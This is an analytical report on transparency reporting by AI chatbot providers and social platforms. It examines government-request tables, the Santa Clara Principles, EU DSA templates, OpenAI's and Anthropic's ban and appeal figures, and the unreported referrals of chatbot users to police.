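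Readers can learn more about Automattic's threshold from these descriptions than from any percentage. They can disagree with the Columbine decision, which resembles the one OpenAI made about the Tumbler Ridge killer in 2025. They can also see how much companies differ. Automattic cited the lack of a target, time and means as a reason to withhold data from the FBI, while OpenAI may report a user to police without any of the three. The examples favor Automattic, though, because it described only requests in which it gave nothing, even though it had produced information in response to most American requests.

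### State demand, company resistance and the missing referrals

Request reports show how much data governments request and how often a company hands it over. They can also reveal changes in what police do, if the company keeps its categories stable. In Canada, the telecoms company Rogers reported a steep fall in "tower dump" requests, which seek data on every phone that connected to a particular mast. The fall came after Rogers and its competitor Telus successfully challenged the practice, according to OpenMedia's *Rogers’ Transparency Report is step in the right direction for privacy*. The challenge probably caused the fall, but without the published counts, only the companies and the police would have known how well it had worked.

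Neither company's tables include referrals to police. OpenAI's emergency row covers only "formal emergency requests from law enforcement agencies", and Anthropic has no row for cases like that of the Florida woman it reported to police.

The standard report leaves out a large number of police referrals. OpenAI announced over 200 for the third quarter of 2026, compared with 146 content requests in the first half of the year. Unless content requests rose very sharply over the summer, OpenAI now contacts police about users more often than authorities serve it with warrants for chats. If most referrals include chats, as the two best-known ones did, police may now obtain chats more often through referrals than through warrants.

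A warrant and a referral can also give police different evidence. Both companies' definitions of content include the chatbot's replies, so a warrant can cover the whole conversation. In the Brazilian and Florida cases, police reportedly received only the user's side. An investigator who wants to know whether ChatGPT encouraged a suspect may therefore need a warrant even after a referral.

### Did voluntary reports change conduct?

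Christopher Parsons, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, has studied whether such reports change what companies and governments do. Citizen Lab's *Christopher Parsons on the effectiveness of telecommunications transparency reports* (2015) summarises a draft in which he found that Canadian telecoms companies' reports counted government requests but tended to lack the context needed to judge how much the numbers mattered.

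*The (In)effectiveness of Voluntarily Produced Transparency Reports* (Parsons, 2017) assesses telecoms reports using the "targeted transparency" model from a 2007 book by Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil. In this model, a company publishes information, outsiders use it to criticise the company, and the company responds by changing its practices and its next report. This cycle continues only if the reports become more useful, more accurate and broader over time.

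Parsons found that voluntary transparency reports had led to some changes in corporate behaviour and interested outsiders, but had mostly failed to make governments more accountable. The effect on companies may also have been modest. The abstract in Citizen Lab's *Chris Parsons on the (in)effectiveness of voluntarily produced transparency reports* (2017) mentions companies adding information to their reports, which is easier than changing how they treat customers' data.

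Parsons's most relevant finding for AI providers is that Canadian companies' reports routinely omitted how the companies helped government surveillance when the law didn't require that help. The law also permits but doesn't require providers to refer a violent threat to police, at least under the US statute on emergency disclosures. He warned that reports could become easier to compare and still conceal as much as they revealed.

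Parsons wrote the main follow-up with Ben Ballard, so it is not independent of the original work. They examined reports that 13 telecoms companies in Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States published between 2013 and 2020. One of their tests was whether a report gave the types of legal request, the number of each, the share complied with and the number of customers affected. Only AT&T, Verizon and Telefónica passed in full. OpenAI's report for the second half of 2025 gives all four for ordinary legal demands, so a report can do well on this test without including any referrals.

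Two Canadian companies, Shaw and Videotron, reported requests in bands of 0–100, though no law required them to. They cited voluntary government guidelines, which they otherwise didn't fully adopt. Ballard and Parsons object that such bands give only the "illusion of transparency", since readers can't tell whether the company received any requests. Bell Canada published no report.

The study includes signs that outside pressure can work. After sharp criticism, Verizon began promising to tell users about requests for their data where the law allows it. TekSavvy, a smaller Canadian provider, used its reports to answer critics' questions and changed some of its policies. The criticism may have had more influence than the reports, because a company can give in to a campaign without publishing figures. Ballard and Parsons did not try to separate the two effects, and left it to later research to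 determine whether better reports make companies or governments more accountable.

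## The Santa Clara Principles and reports on moderation decisions

Reports on government requests leave out what a company decides by itself. Social media companies cover some of those decisions in another kind of transparency report, counting the posts they remove, the accounts they suspend and the appeals they grant. Campaign groups and academics drew up a standard for such reports, the Santa Clara Principles, in 2018 and revised it in 2021. The EU has since made similar reports compulsory, and OpenAI and Anthropic each filed one for 2025. The principles and the EU's format suit public posts better than private chats with an AI, and neither has a place for referrals to police.

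### Numbers

The principles take their name from Santa Clara, California, where a small workshop on content moderation met in February 2018. *Santa Clara Principles 1.0* (Raicu, Suzor and colleagues, 2018) set minimum standards under the headings of numbers, notice and appeal. EFF and the ACLU's Northern California branch helped write them.

Under the first heading, a company should publish the number of posts and accounts that people or software flagged, and the number it then removed or suspended. It should break down both totals by the rule broken, the format of the content (such as text or video), the source of the flag, and the location of the flaggers and the affected users. Ideally, it should publish this data every quarter in a machine-readable format.

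Counting flags as well as removals gives readers a denominator, which OpenAI's total for police referrals lacks.

The 2021 revision of the Santa Clara Principles followed a consultation with more than 50 organisations and individuals. It adds to what companies should report the number of appeals and their outcomes, and the number of posts and accounts they restored without an appeal after noticing their own mistakes. The number of flags was part of the minimum in 2018, but under the revision companies only "should consider" reporting it.

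A provider applying these rules to AI chats would first have to decide what to count. A post is a single item, but a chat can run for weeks, and OpenAI's reviewers look for patterns across several chats. The Brazilian farmer wrote to ChatGPT for almost two months, so a provider could count him as dozens of flagged messages, a few flagged conversations or one flagged account. Accounts are probably the best unit for escalation, because police receive a report about a person.

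The breakdown of flags by source would also look different. On a social network, many flags come from other users. Other users can't see a private chat, so nearly all flags must come from software, and it would be more useful to separate them by type of software, such as hash-matching and classifiers. Outsiders can't collect a sample of private chats to check the company's numbers, as they can with public posts.

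Police referrals would probably still be missing from a report that included every number the principles call for. The revision defines an "action" as any enforcement against a user's content or account for breaking the company's rules, such as removal, downranking or suspension. The list is not exhaustive, but a referral is a warning about a person and may leave the content and account untouched.

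### Notice

Under the 2018 version, a company that removes a post or suspends an account should tell the user which content led to the action, which rule it broke, how the company detected it and how to appeal. The user should be able to read this notice even after losing the account. If a government flagged the content, the company should say so unless the law forbids it. The revision adds that notices should be timely and in the user's language. It allows exceptions, such as for spam or malware, if the company states them clearly in its rules.

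This works well for a ban over a private chat. The company can quote the offending message to the user who wrote it without revealing it to anyone else, and the user learns the reason for the ban.

Users who learn that they have been referred to police could destroy evidence, flee or attack sooner. Even an ordinary ban notice might alert a user to the referral if it cites a threat to kill a named person. But if the provider never tells the user, someone whom police quietly investigated and ruled out as a threat may never find out, and so couldn't complain if the referral was a mistake.

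Delaying the notice would be a sensible compromise. The provider could state in its rules that it will tell users about a referral after a fixed period, unless police give a specific reason to wait longer. The revision's clause on exceptions would allow this. Some cases would need a long delay, for instance if the user is stalking a former partner who has not yet found somewhere safe to live.

Self-harm is different, because early notice can help, as with the warning that ChatGPT gives before OpenAI alerts a user's trusted contact.

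Both versions also recommend showing people who flag content what the company did about it. A woman who reports her ex-boyfriend's threatening chats has a strong interest in knowing whether anyone told the police. But the answer would reveal something about a private account, so a provider might confirm only that it had reviewed her report.

### Appeal

Under the 2018 version, a fair appeal goes to someone not involved in the original decision. The user can add information and is told the result and the reasons for it. The revision adds that the reviewer should know the relevant language and culture. Both versions suggest that independent outside review may be important in the long term.

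A provider can't undo a police visit the way it can restore a wrongly banned account, but an appeal against a referral would still have some value. The provider could tell police that it had misread the chat, which might matter a great deal to someone in custody. It could also correct its own records so that the referral doesn't count against the user the next time software flags the account.

The revision also lets people appeal when a company keeps up a post that someone flagged. Private chats almost entirely lack this safeguard, because the person in danger usually doesn't know the chat exists. Nobody in Tumbler Ridge could have appealed against OpenAI's decision not to call the police in June 2025. Appeal figures can therefore reveal some mistaken escalations but almost no missed cases.

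### State involvement and automated tools

The revision adds rules on government involvement in moderation. Users should know when a state actor asked for or took part in a decision about their content. For each country, companies should report how many government demands they received, who made them, whether a court was involved, how many they acted on, and whether the content broke the law or only the company's rules.

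These rules are about governments that want a company to act against a user, whereas in a referral the company contacts the government. A more relevant recommendation is that companies should disclose any formal or informal working relationship with state actors on flagging content or accounts "or any other action taken by the company". On a broad reading, this would cover OpenAI's promise of direct contacts with Canadian police, and OpenAI should publish how that arrangement works.

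The rules on automated tools fit AI chats better, since software makes the first selection. Under these rules, companies should use automation to remove content or suspend accounts only when they have "sufficiently high confidence" in its quality and accuracy. They should publish when they use automation, the key criteria it applies, how much human oversight it gets, and its accuracy over time and across languages and types of content. The revision also encourages them to open their systems to outside auditors. Publishing detailed criteria might help a user planning an attack avoid detection. Publishing accuracy rates carries much less risk, and rates for each language would show whether a classifier makes more errors in Portuguese than in English.

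By 2021, twelve major companies had endorsed the principles, including Apple, Facebook, Google and Twitter. But the consultation report on the Santa Clara Principles found that only Reddit had fully implemented the 2018 version. Companies could evidently sign up without publishing the figures, which is an argument for making such reports a legal duty. The revision's drafters, however, wrote that they had not designed it as a template for regulation.

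### The EU's reporting template

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is an EU law on online services that carry, store or search for content. It requires all but the smallest companies providing these services to publish a report on content moderation at least once a year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2835* (2024) prescribes two templates for these reports, one for numbers and one for written explanations. Companies had to start collecting data for the new format on 1 July 2025, and the first reports using it were due in early 2026, according to the European Commission's *Implementing Regulation laying down templates concerning the transparency reporting obligations*.

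| Part of the template | What the company reports | What it could show about escalation |
|---|---|---|
| Orders from EU states | Orders to act against content or provide information, by country and type of content, with median response times | Government requests |
| Notices | Reports of illegal content from users and approved "trusted flaggers" | Flags from outside the company |
| Own-initiative moderation | Restrictions on content, payments, services and accounts, by reason, and how many followed purely automated detection | Bans, including for violence and self-harm |
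| Complaints | Appeals, outcomes and median times | Some mistaken bans |
| Automated tools | Accuracy, precision and recall | Errors by software |
| Moderators | Number and languages (very large platforms only) | Capacity to review flags |
| Users | Monthly users by country (very large platforms and search engines only) | A denominator |

Precision is the share of a tool's flagged items that broke a rule. Recall is the share of all rule-breaking items that the tool flagged. Low precision means many false alarms, and low recall means many missed cases, so the template in principle covers both kinds of error.

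This part fits AI chats poorly. The Commission's instructions focus on content that software removed automatically, whereas OpenAI's software passes possible threats to a person who decides what to do. To measure recall, someone would also have to read a sample of chats the software didn't flag, because otherwise the company can't know what the software missed.

The list of reasons has similar problems. It includes self-harm, with suicide as a subcategory, so a company can separate those cases from threats to others. But the subcategories for violence are coordinated harm, general incitement, human exploitation, human trafficking, trafficking in women and girls, and a catch-all. A lone user's private description of a plan to shoot classmates would probably go in the catch-all. The company has to describe what it puts there, so a careful company could create a separate row for credible threats.

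### What OpenAI and Anthropic filed for 2025

OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* covers EU users from January to December 2025. The filing includes five services: ChatGPT, its search feature, customised versions of ChatGPT known as GPTs, a forum for developers, and the first version of the video generator Sora.

OpenAI reported no orders from EU states in 2024 or 2025, but it may have received requests for user data from European police that it didn't count as orders. In its cover letter, OpenAI defines orders as legally binding ones under Article 9 or 10 of the DSA, while the Commission's instructions are broader, "including but not limited to" those articles. OpenAI also refers readers to its reports on government requests, but these have no breakdown by country, so readers can't tell whether any requests came from Europe.

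In the figures for its own enforcement, OpenAI entered warnings as suspensions of the service because the template has no column for warnings. A reader who doesn't know this would think OpenAI had cut off people it had only warned. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing an item and closing the account that posted it adds two to the total.

OpenAI sorts notices by the violation alleged by the person reporting the content. If a user reports something as violence and a reviewer decides it is harassment, the notice still appears under violence. The number of notices in a category therefore can't be used as the denominator for a rate of confirmed violations in that category.

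The median response times can mislead too. OpenAI calculates the figure for a broad category by taking the median of its subcategory medians, regardless of how many notices each subcategory contains. In a hypothetical category, one subcategory has 10,000 notices with a median of 2 hours, and two others have 10 notices each, with medians of 40 and 100 hours. OpenAI would publish 40 hours for the category, although about half of the notices took 2 hours or less. If the largest subcategory were the slow one, the published figure could make a long delay look short. OpenAI discloses the method, but readers need the number of notices in each subcategory to see how much it distorts the result.

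For 2024, the first year it had to report, OpenAI gave no error rate for account bans. It explained that human reviewers typically identified the violations that could lead to a ban, and that internal experts regularly checked the reviewers' work. Its section on accuracy reported a 42% improvement in an automated moderation model on an internal test, consistent across 98% of the languages tested. That figure does not indicate how accurate the model was, and the section described the model as screening GPTs, not deciding whether a user was dangerous.

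Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only May to December 2025 and only "some aspects" of Claude.ai. The overview doesn't list these aspects, but it mentions that Anthropic directs its outside search provider to block certain web addresses. Anthropic also says the template is "not always suitable" for a service like Claude.

OpenAI's filing covers the whole ChatGPT chat interface, whereas Anthropic leaves out any part of Claude that it considers outside the DSA. If both companies banned the same number of Europeans over violent chats, OpenAI might report all of them and Anthropic very few. The EU wanted a common template so that readers could compare companies, but they can't do that while similar companies disagree about what to include.

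### No field for warnings to police

Article 18 of the DSA requires hosting services, which store content for their users, to "promptly inform" police or judicial authorities when they become aware of information that raises a suspicion of a crime involving a threat to someone's life or safety. The duty covers crimes that have already happened, are in progress or are likely to happen. BKA's *What is the notification obligation pursuant to Article 18*, a page by Germany's federal criminal police, quotes the text.

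Article 18 is stricter than US law, which permits such warnings but doesn't require them. It may also go further than OpenAI's policy of reporting an "imminent and credible risk", because it requires only a suspicion and the danger need not be imminent. If Article 18 applies to private chats, OpenAI may have to report some people in Europe whom it would not report elsewhere. It is unclear whether it does, because the rule is about storing users' content and a chat with a bot doesn't clearly fit that description.

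The reporting template has no field for Article 18 warnings. The section on notices covers reports that a company receives about content, and the section on own-initiative moderation covers restrictions that it imposes on users, so neither covers telling the police. A company could mention the warnings in a free-text field, and the Commission encourages voluntary additions, but a filing can be complete without them.

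The DSA defines own-initiative measures by their effect on what users can see or post. As a result, an EU report has a field for the number of posts a company labelled, but none for the number of people it reported to the police.

The European Commission has started to look at how Article 18 works. It consulted companies, police and others between 18 November 2025 and 9 January 2026 (*Factual Summary Report on the targeted consultation*, 2026). In the questionnaire, reproduced in BSA's *Targeted consultation Article 18 DSA* (2026), the Commission acknowledges that which crimes count and what information companies must hand over are still open to interpretation. One aim was to make it easier to report regularly on the notifications that authorities receive, so statistics may eventually come from those authorities.

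BSA, a software industry group, complained in its reply that companies would have to know the criminal law of all 27 member states. It asked what "becoming aware" means and whether a threat from many months ago still counts, and warned that vague terms could lead companies to report too much. BSA's members have an interest in a narrower duty, but the warning is plausible. A company that fears a penalty for not reporting will report weak cases to be safe, and without published figures nobody outside the company would notice.

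Useful statistics on Article 18 should be feasible, because German police already collect the information needed to separate urgent warnings from reports about past crimes. The BKA asks companies that use its online portal to mark whether a report is a "threat case", meaning that someone's life or safety is at risk and harm is reasonably likely in the foreseeable future.

### ChatGPT as a very large search engine

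OpenAI will soon have to report more often. On 31 August 2026 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, making it the first AI chatbot in that category, according to *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* (Hajdari, 2026). The threshold is 45 million monthly users in the EU, and ChatGPT declared more than three times that many, according to *ChatGPT faces EU risk rules after declaring 159.1 million users* (PPC Land, 2026). OpenAI has until about the end of 2026 to comply.

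The law firm Pinsent Masons explains in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* that the new duties include reports every six months, a yearly independent audit and an assessment of the risks ChatGPT creates. The Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" that qualifies for the designation because it can search the web.

Because of that label, OpenAI won't have to report some figures that would help people understand escalation. Very large platforms must report how many moderators they have, which languages those moderators know, and how accurate their automated tools are in each EU language, but the template doesn't require this from search engines. These figures would help show whether a tiny team has more flags than it can review, or whether OpenAI's software works worse in Portuguese than in English.

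OpenAI will have to report the number of monthly users in each EU country, which provides a rough denominator. However, its *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)* help page describes the published user figures as covering ChatGPT's search features. If OpenAI keeps that definition, the total could leave out people who chat without using search, including some whose conversations reviewers read.

### Anthropic's bans and appeals

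Outside the EU's format, Anthropic publishes worldwide totals for bans and appeals. OpenAI's main transparency page has no such totals. Anthropic (2026) reported 1.45 million banned accounts, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 successful appeals for the second half of 2025. It has since released much higher figures for the first half of 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Period | Banned accounts | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals | Share of bans |
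|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

Neither 0.12% nor 3.3% is the rate at which Anthropic wrongly banned accounts in the second half of 2025.

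Reading the 0.12% as an error rate means treating every ban without a successful appeal as correct. But users filed only about 36 appeals for every 1,000 bans. Some users who didn't appeal surely knew they had broken the rules, while others may have missed the notice, opened a new account or switched to another chatbot. If a wrongly banned user doesn't appeal, Anthropic's figures are the same as if the ban had been correct.

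The 3.3% rate covers only people who appealed, and they are unlikely to be typical of banned users. Users with a good case have more reason to appeal, which would make the rate too high for banned users as a whole. Persistent spammers may also appeal routinely, which would push the rate down. There is therefore no good reason to apply it to all 1.45 million bans, which would imply about 47,000 mistakes.

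Appeal outcomes don't always show whether a ban was correct. A second reviewer might overturn a correct ban to give someone another chance, or uphold a mistaken one after misreading the chat in the same way as the first reviewer.

Both percentages are also less precise because an appeal that succeeds in January may concern a ban from December. When Facebook first published similar numbers, it warned in *An Update on How We Are Doing At Enforcing Our Community Standards* (2019) that readers could not directly compare the content appealed in a quarter with the content restored in it. Facebook also restored some posts without an appeal, and sometimes used one person's appeal to restore many copies of the same post. It published restorations with and without an appeal separately. Anthropic publishes only the number of successful appeals, so its figures may leave out accounts that it restored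 on its own initiative.

Finding the real error rate would require reviewing a random sample of bans afresh. If, hypothetically, 20 out of 1,000 were wrong, the error rate would be 2%. That would mean 29,000 wrongly banned accounts in that half-year, about 17 times the number of successful appeals.

Even a perfect error rate for all bans would reveal little about dangerous users, because Anthropic bans people for many reasons. When Anthropic (2025) reported 1.1 million bans in late 2024, it gave only violations of its usage policy as a reason, and Anthropic (2025) did the same in August 2025. By January 2026, it also listed breaches of its terms of service and of its rules on supported countries. Someone who uses Claude from an unsupported country and someone who describes a murder plan can therefore each count as one banned account. Because the wording changed, the later totals may also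 include bans that the earlier ones left out.

The figures for 2026 are harder to explain. Compared with the previous six months, bans rose about eightfold and appeals rose almost as much, but successful appeals rose about 25-fold. Anthropic may have introduced a new detection system that made more mistakes, or one faulty rule may have caused a large batch of wrongful bans that it later reversed. It may also have become more lenient on appeal. A flood of fake accounts could explain many of the extra bans, but it would probably have lowered the share of banned users who appealed, which hardly changed. More mistakes seem the most likely explanation, though a breakdown of bans by reason would give a much more reliable answer.

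Anthropic already includes this kind of breakdown in its child-safety figures. In the first half of 2026 it sent 15,079 reports to NCMEC, the US clearinghouse. Hash-matching of known images produced 12,614 of them, and a classifier for new images produced 2,018. Another 193 concerned grooming, enticement, trafficking or imminent risk to a child. These groups total 14,825, and Anthropic doesn't explain the remaining 254.

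This is close to the breakdown by source that the Santa Clara Principles recommend. Without it, readers might think Anthropic's staff had judged the intentions of 15,000 suspected abusers, when most of the reports came from matching files against a database. The 193 are probably the most similar to police referrals, because someone usually has to interpret what the user meant. Anthropic published that small and sensitive number, so it could presumably also publish how many users it reports to police over threats of violence.

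## What researchers found when they tested transparency reports

Social media companies have published far more about their own decisions than AI providers have. Researchers have tried to use those figures to compare companies and judge how well they moderate, but have mostly failed. Some of the numbers they needed were missing, which companies could fix by publishing them. Other problems came from how companies defined and collected their numbers, and a longer report wouldn't have solved those.

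### What banned users couldn't find out

In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About Transparency?*, Suzor, Myers West and colleagues (2019) analysed 380 reports from people who had lost a post or an account. The users had sent these reports to Onlinecensorship.org, a campaign website, between November 2015 and August 2017. In 108 reports, the user wasn't sure which content had triggered the platform's action. Only half of the users, 190, were confident that they understood the decision. Many others supplied their own explanation, and 96 suspected political motives. One conservative blamed Facebook's young employees for taking offence too easily, while a feminist suspected that Facebook had hostile male moderators.

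People who write to a campaign website are probably angrier than most, so these shares don't apply to moderated users in general. But the sample doesn't affect another argument by Suzor and colleagues, that totals of complaints and removals can't show whether the decisions were good. If one company removes 1,000 posts correctly and another removes 1,000 but gets half of them wrong, both publish the same number. The researchers had helped write the Santa Clara Principles, under which companies should publish such totals, but they regarded the totals as only a starting point. They wanted independent researchers to have detailed data on individual decisions in order to find bias and error.

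Police referrals are even harder to study this way. Users may never learn of a referral, so a similar survey would mainly reach people whom officers had visited or arrested.

### Thirteen reports against one standard

In *How transparent are transparency reports?*, Urman and Makhortykh (2023) checked whether companies published the numbers that the 2021 version of the Santa Clara Principles recommends. They examined 13 reports from ten companies, including Google, Meta, Twitter, TikTok and Amazon. They began with the latest reports available in November 2021 and added newer ones up to August 2022.

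None of the 13 reports contained everything the researchers looked for. The reports were most complete on government requests, and all except the one from Twitch, Amazon's live-streaming service, gave the number of requests by country. They were less complete on the companies' own decisions. Only Snapchat gave full figures for the posts it removed and the accounts it suspended, and eight reports didn't give the total number of appeals.

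The reports were weakest on flags. Six of them, including Meta's, TikTok's and YouTube's, gave no total number of flags. Snapchat gave a total for each country, but readers couldn't tell whether it covered all flags or only those from users. If an AI provider's report lacked a clear total, readers couldn't tell how strictly its reviewers filter cases.

Twitch's report was also the only one that mentioned cases the company itself had escalated to law enforcement. Urman and Makhortykh couldn't tell whether the other companies never did this or just didn't publish it. The second is much more likely for companies of that size. The Santa Clara Principles don't cover this information, so it didn't count towards Twitch's compliance, and Twitch did badly on government requests. Anyone who used those results to find the most informative report on police referrals would therefore have chosen the wrong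 one.

This kind of scoring also can't detect false or misleading numbers, because a company gets credit for publishing a figure whether or not it is right. In Germany, Facebook published a figure that was technically accurate but almost useless.

### How Facebook received only 886 complaints

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) took full effect in January 2018. It required large social networks to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and to publish figures on those complaints every six months. *Reading between the lines and the numbers* (Heldt, 2019) compared the first reports. The table adds some later figures.

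| Complaints under NetzDG | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–June 2018 | 886 | 264,818 | 214,827 |
| July–December 2018 | 500 | 256,462 | 250,957 |
| January–June 2019 | 674 | – | – |
| January–June 2021 | 77,671 | – | – |
| January–June 2022 | 170,233 | 829,370 | – |

Facebook had the most users of the three and by far the fewest complaints. Heldt traced the difference to the complaint form. On Twitter and YouTube, users could make a NetzDG complaint through the ordinary tool for flagging a post. Facebook put its form on a separate page, reached through a link near the company's legal information, and the form warned that a false statement could be punishable. Users who clicked the ordinary button beside a post saw only Facebook's own categories, such as harassment and hate speech, and Facebook didn't count their report as a NetzDG complaint.

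Wagner, Rozgonyi and colleagues (2020), in *Regulating transparency?*, compared how Facebook and Twitter had designed their reports and complaint tools under NetzDG. They connected the case to "dark patterns", design techniques that manipulate users, and argued that a company controls what its data reveals partly by choosing how to present it. Sekwenz, Wagner and Parkin (2025) found that design choices, such as the number of steps in a complaint, also affect how transparent people expect the process to be under the DSA.

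In July 2019, Germany's Federal Office of Justice fined Facebook €2 million for its first report. The office considered the complaint form "too hidden" and concluded that the report covered only a fraction of users' complaints about illegal posts, according to the Library of Congress' *Germany* (2019). It also objected to what Facebook had published about its staff and its replies to complainants. Officials found discrepancies between the report and another in which Facebook described how it enforced its own rules, according to Drabiniok's *Federal Office for Justice fines Facebook* (2019).

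In *Schriftliche Stellungnahme* (2020), a written statement to parliament, the office's president, Heinz-Josef Friehe, said that companies' first reports had fallen short on nearly every point the law required. Some companies improved their later reports considerably after his office challenged them. Facebook contested its fine, which was still not final in June 2020.

Facebook's complaint figures didn't change much until it put a link to the complaint form beside each post. Facebook's *NetzDG* (2019) shows 674 complaints for the first half of 2019. The company began adding the link in the second half of 2020, and everyone in Germany had it by the first half of 2021. Facebook's *NetzDG Transparency Report July 2021* (2021) lists 77,671 complaints for those six months, 115 times as many as two years earlier.

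Complaints also rose on Twitter, so the new link may not explain the whole increase. HateAid, a German organisation that supports victims of online abuse, lists 829,370 complaints for Twitter and 170,233 for Facebook in the first half of 2022. Twitter's total had roughly tripled in four years. At that rate, Facebook's 886 complaints would have grown to about 2,800. Most of the rest of Facebook's increase probably came from making the form easier to find.

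Moving the form also changed how many posts a complaint could cover. On the old form, a user could list several posts in one complaint, and the 886 complaints in early 2018 covered 1,704 posts. The link beside a post allowed only one post per complaint, and several people could complain about the same post, so the 77,671 complaints in early 2021 covered only 67,028 different posts. Between those two periods, complaints rose 88-fold, while the number of posts they covered rose 39-fold. A company could accurately report either increase, so it could choose the one that suited it.

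The breakdown by type of crime is less reliable than it looks. Users could cite several of the 19 listed parts of the criminal code in a single complaint, and they cited about three on average. They cited the section on threatening to commit a serious crime 8,789 times and the one on treasonous forgery 6,084 times, though Facebook is unlikely to have contained thousands of treasonous forgeries. The table counts the sections users selected, so it is a poor guide to how many threats there were.

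An AI provider has the same freedom when it counts referrals. Suppose it reports 200 users through an official police portal and 300 more by phoning officers it knows. If it defines a referral as a report through the portal, it can truthfully publish a total of 200. If it later makes all its reports through the portal, the published total will rise to 500, even though police are hearing about the same number of people.

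### One record for every decision

The EU has tried to address the weakness of totals by collecting individual decisions. Under the DSA, online platforms must send a statement of reasons to a public database when they restrict content. Kaushal and colleagues, in *Automated Transparency* (2024), call the database revolutionary because earlier reports gave only totals for six months or more. The duty applies to online platforms, which may not include chatbots, but the database is the largest test so far of whether much more detailed reporting solves the problem.

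*The DSA Transparency Database* (Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci, 2023) analysed all 353.12 million records that eight social media platforms submitted to the database in its first 100 days. The researchers looked for contradictions within the data and compared it with the platforms' own transparency reports. They found inconsistencies throughout, with the most at X, and concluded that the data might not be reliable because companies report on themselves.

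X said in its transparency reports that it moderated some content automatically, but it recorded no automated decisions in the database, according to *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025), which reviews the earlier research. Facebook and Instagram reported extensive use of fully automated moderation but also recorded no fully automated decisions. Perhaps someone filled in the database carelessly, or perhaps the companies defined "automated" differently in the reports and the database, but outsiders can't tell which from the data.

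The same confusion could easily arise with AI chats. OpenAI says that trained staff assess flagged material, but an "assessment" could mean reading a week of conversations or approving a software recommendation in five seconds, and both would count as human review.

The first studies covered only the database's early months, so some of the faults they found may have arisen because it was new. *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) describes a later and more complete study with similar results. Platforms formally complied with the DSA but left out many optional but informative details, and their records still contradicted their reports.

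Platforms also make heavy use of a catch-all category. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* (2026) used language models to match the database's categories with the rules in companies' terms and conditions, and its findings partly excuse what looks like evasion. Some options under the catch-all category overlap with more specific categories, so the same rule can reasonably go in either. The categories also suit some kinds of service better than others, though all must use the same list.

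Readers can see the overlap in the published list. The findings from the language models are weaker, because the models agreed only modestly with the one person who checked them. The study covered companies' rules, not their decisions, so it can't show how much of the vagueness comes from bad categories and how much from unwilling companies. Either way, the EU's reporting template may have the same problem, because it has its own catch-all category for violence.

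*Record Sufficiency* (2026) examines what a single record must contain for people to understand later how an unsettled claim came to be treated as a fact. Its author used ten questions to assess 25 real statements of reasons, one per platform, with a language model coding the answers and the author then checking them. Every statement included the platform's name and whether the decision was automated. But only five platforms stated that the content wasn't illegal, which would help a reader see that it had merely broken the platform's rules.

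A referral is also an unproven claim that police may treat as fact. If each referral had a record of the date, the type of threat and the threshold the case met, outsiders could count referrals properly. They would still need the chat to judge whether the reviewer had mistaken a short story for a threat. The EU database has the same limit because it must leave out personal data.

### How AI companies score

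For AI companies, the best-known comparison is *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, whose first edition (2023) scored ten companies on 100 questions, such as whether a company discloses the size of its model. A company gets a point for each question it satisfies. The questions fall into three groups of similar size, covering the resources used to build a model, the model itself and what happens after its release.

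*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gave companies an average score of 40.69, compared with 58 in 2024 and 37 in 2023. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses, such as IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer, were much more open than those that serve consumers. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Amazon all scored in the middle. The researchers suspect that these five want to avoid a low score but see little to gain from a high one.

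The 2025 edition added questions about usage data and monitoring, among other subjects, and scored several companies for the first time, so the fall from 58 to 40.69 doesn't necessarily mean that companies became more secretive. A score also partly measures how much effort a company put into the exercise, since companies that prepared their own submissions and worked closely with the researchers scored considerably higher.

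The index reveals little about escalation. The relevant questions in the first edition included whether a company disclosed how it enforced its usage policy, whether it justified its actions to the users affected and whether they could appeal. OpenAI's public description of flags, reviewers and bans would largely satisfy the first question without any figures. The overall score also covers training data and computing power, so a company could gain ten points without revealing anything new about whom it reports to police.

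### Which faults more detail would cure

A missing denominator is the easiest fault to fix because the company only has to publish one more number, such as how many accounts it investigated in depth.

Facebook's 2021 report gives the numbers of both complaints and posts, which is clearer than a single total would have been. To make the units clear for referrals, a provider could give both the number of users it reported and the number of reports it sent. It would also have to keep both definitions the same from one edition to the next, or recalculate the old figures when the definitions changed.

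Adding detail to a catch-all category can make the figures less consistent. Splitting "other violence" into ten subcategories that overlap with the existing ones, for example, gives reviewers more places to put the same case. The categories need clear boundaries first. Reviewers would find it easier to apply "threat to a named person" and "threat to a place or group" consistently than "general incitement" and "coordinated harm", though some cases would still fit both of the first two categories.

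Detail doesn't help when a company's definition leaves out most cases. NetzDG required companies to break down the posts they removed after complaints by reason. No breakdown of Facebook's 886 complaints could have revealed the much larger number that users had made through the ordinary reporting button, and it could even have made the report look thorough. The Federal Office of Justice insisted that companies count complaints from every channel. The equivalent for an AI provider would be to count every warning about a user that it volunteers to police, whether by portal, email or phone.

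Detail in a company's reports helps to expose contradictions between its figures. Researchers noticed the contradiction in what X reported about automation only because the company had described the same thing twice, and they still didn't know which version was right.

### Can disclosure replace accountability?

Some critics think transparency reports can do harm. Suzor and colleagues warn that companies can use transparency as "theater" to ward off demands for real accountability. A company that publishes a report every six months can point to it when legislators propose binding rules. Urman and Makhortykh similarly warn of "transparency-washing", where a company publishes plenty about procedure to distract from more important questions. They found that companies were most open about government requests and least open about their own moderation. That could also have an innocent explanation,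 because many of these reports began as a response to the Snowden leaks.

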